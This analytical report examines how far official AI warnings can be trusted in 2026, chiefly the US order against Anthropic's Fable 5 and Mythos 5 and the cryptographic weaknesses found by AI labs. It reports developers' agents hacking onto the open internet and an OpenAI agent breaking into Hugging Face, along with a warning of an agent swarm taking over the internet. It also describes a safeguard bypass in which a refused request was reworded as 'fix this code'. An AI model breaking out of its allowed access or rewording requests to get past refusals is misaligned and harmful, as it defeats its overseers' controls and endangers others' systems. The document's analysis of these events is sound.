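The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Officials could have gained support for their warnings by letting the public suspect an attack. Their statement was more honest, and it gives people some reason to believe them when they do blame an attack.

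AI did play an indirect part, because organisations were rushing to fix flaws it had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to that kind of work. The Five Eyes agencies had urged everyone to install updates faster, so some of the disruption may have been caused by the precautions themselves. A cost-loss calculation that assigns almost no cost to faster updates omits this disruption.

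### Chinese copying of American models

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

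The accusation is about something already happening, so in principle someone could check it now. The American labs could match suspicious accounts to the Chinese companies, but outsiders cannot see the account records. Testing the Chinese models would provide only limited evidence, because a model can pick up another's habits from AI-written text on the web.

It is harder to establish how much the copying matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Deciding between these views would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. American companies also stand to gain from action against their rivals, so sceptics can point to a motive. The accusation may well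 be right, but it will remain unverified until the agencies or the labs publish evidence.

### What the warners missed

The largest surprise of the summer of 2026 was that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others hacked their way onto the open internet, and an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The NCSC's assessments of 2024 and 2025 had considered hostile people who use AI or attack it, but not a developer's own agent breaking into someone else's systems. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, had discussed loss of control in January 2025, but it reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities.

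After these incidents, some company leaders warned of much worse. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a swarm of AI agents that could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the takeover would work, how the agents would survive on hijacked computers, or how they would escape the police. Unlike the Five Eyes statement, Amodei's warning names a recognisable event and a rough deadline, so everyone will know by late 2027 whether it happened, but this gives listeners no more reason to believe the warning now.

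Forecasters outside government have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

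Todd had been more bullish than most, but still guessed too low. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. The analyst's decision to report this miss suggests that the aim was not only to vindicate the optimists.

These results suggest that official forecasts could also miss threats more often than they raise false alarms. In January 2024 the NCSC assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI over the two years its forecast covered, and in 2025 it doubted that attacks would soon run without people. But faster progress in AI does not bring harm at the same rate. Models went from weak to excellent at advanced mathematics in about the time it took attackers to become faster at exploiting old weaknesses. People remember warnings of disasters that didn't happen far more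 readily than they remember officials calling something unlikely, so a tally from memory will make governments look more alarmist than they have been.

### Whether the public trusts governments on AI

Polls on AI mostly ask whether people trust their government to regulate it, not whether they believe its warnings. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults and 53% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. A later Pew survey asked a similar question in 25 countries. The share who trusted their own country to regulate AI well ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, with a median of 55%. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not.

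In the United States, with a Republican in the White House, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. Much of this trust therefore seems to depend on who is in power and to have little to do with AI. Even a well-supported official warning will probably face partisan distrust from the start, as Ridge's terrorism alerts did in 2004.

An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Dozens of the current and former officials surveyed for *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Many Americans thus already fear AI but don't trust the government to deal with it. They may accept an official warning because it fits what they already believe, yet object to whatever the government orders in response.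 No poll has yet tracked the same people before and after a failed AI warning, so nobody knows whether the cry-wolf effect has begun.

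## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department went beyond warning about AI and told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later without saying that it had been wrong, and it has not published the evidence it acted on. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, and from unnamed officials who talked to reporters.

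### How the two models differ

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. One of its main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like steps towards a cyber attack.

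A classifier has to trade misses against false alarms, as a tornado forecaster does. Anthropic set the cut-off for Fable 5's classifier low, accepting that it would block many harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security workers joked on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive work.

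Anthropic also said at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model jailbreak-proof. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

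### From a phone call to a shutdown

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested, and also develops its own AI. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the finding, and then the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Reporters disagree about why Jassy raised it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, were told that he mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and that he also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, were told that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also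 called senior officials. Those calls may not be independent corroboration, because Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little evidence, just as Curveball's hundred reports all came from one source.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and other models could do the same things. Someone at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, an adviser to President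 Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any transfer of the models abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, "until further notice", under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

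Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. The talks seemed stuck two days later, but on June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's paper is not public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic gave it to her, and she later signed an open letter against the order, so she is not neutral. Her account, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is still the most detailed available.

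The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an older Anthropic model, Opus, to look for security problems in the code, but Fable 5 refused. They then changed the request to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that test whether the fixes worked. Moussouris says this "is not a guardrail bypass", because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day.

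Anthropic's account changed slightly over the 18 days. On June 12 it said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may well be what Moussouris calls a test script, because the obvious way to check that a repair works is to try the attack it is meant to stop. An official could therefore describe as an attack tool the same file that a defender would call a test.

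A White House official told Cai and Haslett that Amazon's findings had been "run past" the National Security Agency and that officials felt they had "proof". The NSA has not published its assessment, so outsiders do not know whether the agency confirmed that the technique worked, that it was dangerous, or only that Amazon had described it correctly.

### Several reasons for one order

The jailbreak is only one of the reasons that officials have given, in public or in private:

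| Reason | Where it comes from | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Users could get past Fable 5's safeguards | Sacks and unnamed officials | Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of the Amazon paper |
| Foreign military intelligence could use the models | Lutnick's letter | Nothing, since the letter names no case |
| A group linked to China may already have used Mythos | An unnamed source | Nothing |
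| Anthropic did not take the problem seriously | An unnamed source, and Sacks in milder terms | Conflicting accounts of the calls |

The passages of Lutnick's letter that reporters have quoted don't mention a jailbreak. The letter refers to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter doesn't explain what those users could do with the models, and that it uses a rule about specific countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

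The suspicion about China comes from Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, whose source could not identify the group or say how it had got in. Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan summarise a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 to receive Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

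The China explanation fits the order better than the jailbreak does. Mythos 5's partners already have it with fewer safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak to use it for hacking. If the problem was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, the government had little reason to take Mythos 5 away from the organisations repairing important software. A limit on foreigners also wouldn't stop an American criminal who has learned the jailbreak. Both features make sense if the government was mainly worried about who was getting Mythos and the jailbreak prompted it to act. But this is an inference from the order's terms, and the government could also have drafted them badly in a hurry.

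The explanation matters because a warning can be tested only against the danger it was about. If officials acted because of Chinese access, showing that the jailbreak was trivial would not prove the order was a mistake. In that case, the public was debating the wrong evidence, and the government let the debate continue.

### Whether it was a false alarm

Even for the jailbreak alone, the verdict changes with the question:

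| Question | Verdict on the warning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers get past a safeguard? | Hit, though a minor one | Fable 5 refused one request and accepted a reworded one |
| Did this give them abilities unavailable elsewhere? | False alarm for what Amazon showed, unverified beyond that | Anthropic's tests of other models |
| Did harm follow, or did the order avert it? | No known harm, averted harm unverified | Anthropic's statements |

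Moussouris and Anthropic both say that the danger was small, but Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. Anthropic says there was one, and trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It places the behaviour within its safety margin, which covers tasks that are probably harmless but that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse anyway. On that account, the safeguard did not work as intended, and Amazon was right to report the failure.

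But a narrow jailbreak is weak evidence of danger, because testers find one in almost every model. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in ten would lead to serious attacks if released, and that testers find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. Finding one should then raise an official's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. If testers find a universal jailbreak in 30% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones, finding one should raise the estimate to about 77%. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by June 30. Anthropic made the same point less formally when it complained that the government's standard would stop every new model from every company.

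The administration answers that a leak matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, since it says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts.

Anthropic says that several weaker models also found the flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report's tests. It also tested eight other models on the report's single exploit demonstration, and all eight produced it. They included the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls cannot withdraw. The signatories of the open letter made a similar claim about the Amazon findings and staked their reputations on it, although most had not read the paper.

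These tests show that Amazon's demonstration was not special. They don't show that the technique was harmless, because the flaws in the demonstration were too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. An official would want to know whether "fix this code" would also have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but that covers only what the researchers saw, not what a more determined attacker might have got. Someone could settle this by running the original technique on hard, previously unknown flaws with the old safeguards in place. If Anthropic or the government did so, neither has published the result.

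Before acting, the government could have checked whether other models could do what the report described, which was the easier half of the question. Anthropic made that comparison in less than a day, finding by the evening of June 12 that GPT-5.5 could. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis.

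CAISI has not published an analysis of the bypass. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, the company does not say when CAISI reached this view, and strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

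Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and it described none in its June 30 account. The order may have averted some harm by taking the model away and by pushing Anthropic to build the new classifier, which Amodei had reportedly declined to do when first asked. This is the prevention paradox again, but here we can partly check how much harm the order could have averted. Other models that could do the same work stayed on sale throughout the 18 days, so an attacker who wanted only what Amazon had demonstrated lost nothing. The order can have averted much harm only if the bypass led to more than Amazon had demonstrated, or if someone was misusing Mythos itself.

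The cost-loss threshold depends heavily on whether attackers can use other models. Suppose shutting the models down costs a fiftieth of what a wave of attacks would. If the shutdown prevents the whole loss, the threshold is 2%. If attackers can do nine tenths of the damage with other models, the shutdown prevents only a tenth of the loss, and the threshold rises to 20%. If the shutdown also slows down defenders, the threshold rises further, and above 100% no probability of attack would justify it.

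A brief shutdown is easier to defend than a permanent one. Officials who learned on Thursday of a flaw in a powerful model couldn't know by Friday how serious it was, and Anthropic could restore access later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank. That argument supports a pause of a few days while experts check. It gives less support to an order with no end date that kept the models offline for more than two weeks, when the basic comparison had taken hours.

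### What the order cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. Anthropic said the model it had to recall was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company was preparing to go public at the time. Organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software also lost access to it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had depended on the models.

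About 100 security executives and researchers signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, including Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and asked the government to commit to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes a report that some signatories had been warning about the dangers of Mythos in April. These signatories could reasonably have changed their minds, or have thought the model dangerous and the order useless, but readers who remember the April warnings may wonder how much to rely on the June letter.

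Some of the harm outlasted the order. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 then passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so will be left more exposed, and that every American developer is now under pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive. The people who had campaigned for Fable 5's return got it back with more false alarms. How many more is unclear, because Anthropic gives the new classifier's success rate against the Amazon technique but not the rate at which it blocks harmless work.

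### How allies and rivals reacted

Allied politicians talked mostly about dependence on American technology rather than the danger of the models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Euronews (2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, calling the cut-off a wake-up call. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, used the same phrase in the title of its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and urged European states to master their technological dependencies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls the allied reactions mixed.

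The order's effect is hard to assess because the European Union had started a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month. But the EU pressed for guaranteed access to Mythos rather than thanking Washington for stopping Fable 5, as it might have done if it had believed the model was a serious threat. An American warning that also cuts allies off from the product gives them a reason to doubt both the warning and the supplier, even if the danger is real.

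The Chinese developer Zhipu AI launched a new model, GLM-5.2, on June 13 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American AI. Zhipu's shares rose 33%. The rise doesn't measure how much the ban helped the company, because Zhipu must have prepared the model before the order and investors may have liked the model itself.

### Why the government relented

In his letters, Lutnick presented the reversal as progress, not as a correction. On June 26 he wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that talks had "yielded significant progress". According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, his June 30 letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the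 controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company will give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues work that Anthropic says it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, and some follows a June 2 executive order on testing models before release. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

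According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They did not get these, because no developer knows how to make them. The publicly known changes between June 12 and June 30 were a classifier aimed at one technique and a set of promises. These changes are equally consistent with a government that found a real problem and got it fixed and with one that overreacted and needed a way to back down without embarrassment.

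Government agencies also disagreed with one another. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), several agencies had concluded by June 27 that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. Kessler later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter. A review might have revealed the disagreement before the shutdown.

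The legal basis was doubtful too. Users of Fable 5 send it questions over the internet and never receive the model, and export rules have generally not treated such remote access as an export. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which spared it from defending them while they were in force. That may have been another motive for lifting them, but nobody has shown that it was.

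### Suspected motives and the effect on trust

Many people had reason to suspect the government's motives, as they had with Ridge's. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in October of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation, said the earlier dispute had nothing to do with the order. Senator Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons for the order. His criticism carries some weight because he clearly took the danger seriously, having raised the alarm about Mythos and classified systems the day before the order.

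Amazon's motives are less clear. It competes with Anthropic in AI, so sceptics have reason to suspect its report, but it also stood to lose money on its investment in Anthropic and on the cloud services it sells to the company. The evidence is consistent with Amazon having found a flaw and told the authorities without expecting them to respond as they did.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the episode changed trust in official AI warnings or compliance with them. The closest measure comes from prediction markets, where traders in mid-June put the chance that Fable 5 would return before July 1 at about 70%. They expected the order to be short-lived, but that could have been because they thought the warning was false or because they thought Anthropic would quickly fix the problem.

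Other companies may even have become more compliant. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order. OpenAI might have limited its release this way without the order against Anthropic, so this one case can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the new process.

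If companies are complying because they fear another letter, their behaviour will reveal little about whether they believe the next warning, since a company facing criminal penalties has to comply even when it has doubts. A loss of belief would show up in other places, such as whether security teams act on advice that carries no penalty, whether researchers keep reporting jailbreaks to officials, and whether allied governments restrict a model when Washington asks them to. Amazon's employees were already joking that their company had "snitched". A researcher who expects a report to end in a shutdown may tell only the developer, and the government would then have less evidence for its next warning.

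## How outsiders can check a warning whose evidence is secret

When a government keeps its evidence secret, as the Commerce Department did with its June order, the public can only choose whether to trust the people who have seen it. Publishing the evidence can be worse, because a paper explaining how to break a common form of encryption would help criminals long before everyone could replace it. Before the invasion of Ukraine, officials could hide their sources and still publish conclusions that outsiders could compare with Russian troop movements, but a secret flaw in mathematics has no visible signs that outsiders could check.

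Outsiders can partly check a warning whose evidence is secret in several ways. These methods prove different things to different people, and each can fail. The cryptography warnings of late 2026 are a good test of them because two findings came out within three days, and only one included its evidence.

### Two findings that people confused

Most encryption on the internet relies on either RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, a newer method with shorter keys. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break both. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore released replacements, called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

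In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI could break encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that cryptographers had set up a panel to assess such claims, although nobody had published evidence of a practical attack. Two announcements followed:

| | Lattice results | Secret weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 30, by Anthropic | December 2, by US agencies |
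| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | The new standards, in theory | Some cryptography in use today |
| Evidence | Public papers | Secret |
| Who has assessed them | The panel, NIST and other cryptographers | The US government and Britain's NCSC |
| Main open question | Whether someone will improve the attack | Which algorithms are weak, and how weak |

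Officials added to the confusion. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that discoveries AI companies had disclosed about cryptography now in use did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. In that notice the agency called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

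Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years, while hardly anyone cares who will read their shopping history 75 years from now. The NSA's customers and the general public therefore have very different cost-loss thresholds, and most people heard the message meant for the NSA's customers.

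### What open evidence allowed

Anthropic showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 named members who serve in a personal capacity, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as each structured part of the lattice gets bigger. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep those parts at a fixed size of 256 and gain strength by using more of them, so the attack weakens them only slightly. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions. It expects researchers to improve the attack but recommended continuing the switch. NIST (2026)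 said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Both assessors had an interest in the outcome, since NIST chose the standards and some CIRG members helped design them. The panel also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs, which could have introduced errors. These are modest worries here because the papers are public, and a rival who wanted to embarrass the panel could redo the estimate. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

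Some results are easier to check than others, even when the evidence is open. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a CIRG member, discusses this in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which followed Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). That July work included an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys. A small theoretical speed-up can't be demonstrated this way. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what its authors claim.

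### Guesses about the secret weaknesses

Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since nobody had announced the progress in quantum machines that a quantum attack would need.

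The list of methods is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Matishak and Martin, the government had not approved any of them for national security systems and the NSA did not say that they were broken. The agency could have been repeating old rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier offered more direct support, writing that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common elliptic curve, was broken. But cryptographers call a method broken if any attack beats its promised strength, even an impractical one. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

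Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

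Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves to prove who authorised a payment, fell sharply that week while cybersecurity shares rose sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the companies' reassuring statement on December 5, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. We can't judge from prices whether the flaw is serious, because a trader who thinks a warning is false may still sell if others are likely to panic.

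The secrecy worked badly because attackers got a short list of algorithms to study while the public still had no proof. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that frightened organisations may also replace their encryption too quickly and cause outages.

### Review by cleared outside experts

A government can give outside experts security clearances, show them the evidence and let them publish a verdict. The reviewers can then judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the warning. Everyone else has to rely on their verdict, which is still useful if the reviewers have the right skills and nothing to gain from the outcome.

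Expert endorsements of a warning are less reliable when the agency that issued it can choose which experts to name. Suppose a warning rests on weak evidence, and each expert independently has a 30% chance of endorsing it. If the agency quietly consults five experts and names only those who agree, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one endorsement to publish (1 − 0.7⁵). Publishing the reviewers' names before they see the evidence prevents the agency from leaving out those who disagree.

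Secrecy rules can also silence a reviewer who disagrees. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who speaks out risks losing access to the biggest event in their field. A better arrangement would be to agree on the questions before the review, such as whether the flaw exists and whether a criminal gang could use it within two years. Reviewers could then publish yes-or-no answers and the number who dissented, without describing the method.

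CIRG would be an obvious choice for this work, but its published assessment covers only the lattice results. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk. Soghoian also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

### Repetition by a second agency

A second agency can repeat the work behind a warning and report whether it gets the same answer. Its report is persuasive to allied governments, which often know how good the agency is, and to members of the public who trust it more than whoever issued the warning. This check suits mathematics better than most intelligence, because an ally can work through a proof but cannot interview a spy again.

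On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He referred questions to the NSA about who had made it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The public accounts don't establish whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves or accepted the American account.

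How much the NCSC's endorsement should raise a listener's confidence depends on how the agency checked the finding. Suppose the NCSC would call a real flaw valid 95% of the time, and a listener starts out 60% sure that this flaw is real. If the agency did little more than accept the briefing, it might also have called a mistaken finding valid 80% of the time, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 64%. If it checked the mathematics and would have endorsed a mistaken finding only 5% of the time, confidence should rise to 97%. The NCSC could show listeners which figure is closer by saying in one sentence what it had done.

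Other apparent confirmations were less independent still:

| Who | What they had to go on | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, December 3 | A classified US briefing | Perhaps a check of the mathematics |
| British prime minister's office, December 3 | Probably the same briefing | Political support |
| Eight technology companies, December 2 | Two were the source, and Cloudflare had a briefing | Support for the advice |
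| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | Their own research | An account of where the finding came from |

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, and that the government was referring to these on December 2. Two separate discoveries are the best public reason to believe that something is wrong. But the companies didn't say whether they had found the same weakness, and they withheld the dates. They had also consulted the government about "what to disclose and when", so the American statements don't count as independent reports. Both companies also benefit when people believe their models are powerful.

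The companies' actions are harder to fake than their statements. They moved the switch of their own systems to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will require money and effort. The NCSC, however, left its deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030. A real weakness therefore seems likely, but its severity is unverified.

### Showing the result without the method

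Outsiders can check claims about some attacks without having to trust reviewers. For example, they can generate new elliptic-curve keys, publish the public halves and keep the private halves secret. If a lab can then produce the private halves, it has shown that it can break that kind of key without revealing how.

Demonstrating the attack proves the ability to anyone who watches, but only if the attack is practical. A method that cuts the computing time from a trillion years to a billion would be an important discovery, but it couldn't be demonstrated this way. The lab could run it on much smaller keys, but would then have to argue that it works at full size. A successful demonstration also confirms to attackers which algorithm to study, which is often a large part of the work, though there may be less left to protect after the leaks about P-256.

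### Disclosure after a fixed delay

The warner can also promise to publish the evidence on a set date. Security researchers do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Once the evidence is public, anyone can check whether the warning was justified, and a warner who expects this has a reason to be careful.

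Outside checking works especially well when a warning concerns mathematics, because the prevention paradox cannot hide the weakness. A flaw in an algorithm remains after everyone has stopped using it. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that the December weaknesses "have always existed".

The long delay is a problem. Replacing encryption takes years, and in June President Trump gave US agencies until 2035 to finish. If whoever issued the warning waited until the last system was replaced, they would publish the evidence long after most people had made up their minds. Publication would also expose any old messages that spies had recorded and stored. Whoever sets the publication date can usually postpone it, and has a strong incentive to do so if the evidence turns out to be embarrassing.

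Releasing the evidence in stages would help outsiders check the warning. The government could name the affected algorithms within months, report a year later how much strength they had lost, and publish the method last. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for any of these disclosures.

### Legislators and inspectors

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside, and legislators on intelligence committees can see secret records and question officials. They can establish what officials knew, when they knew it, and whether the public warning matched the evidence, though they are poorly placed to judge whether a proof is right. Their findings can persuade the public when members of rival parties agree.

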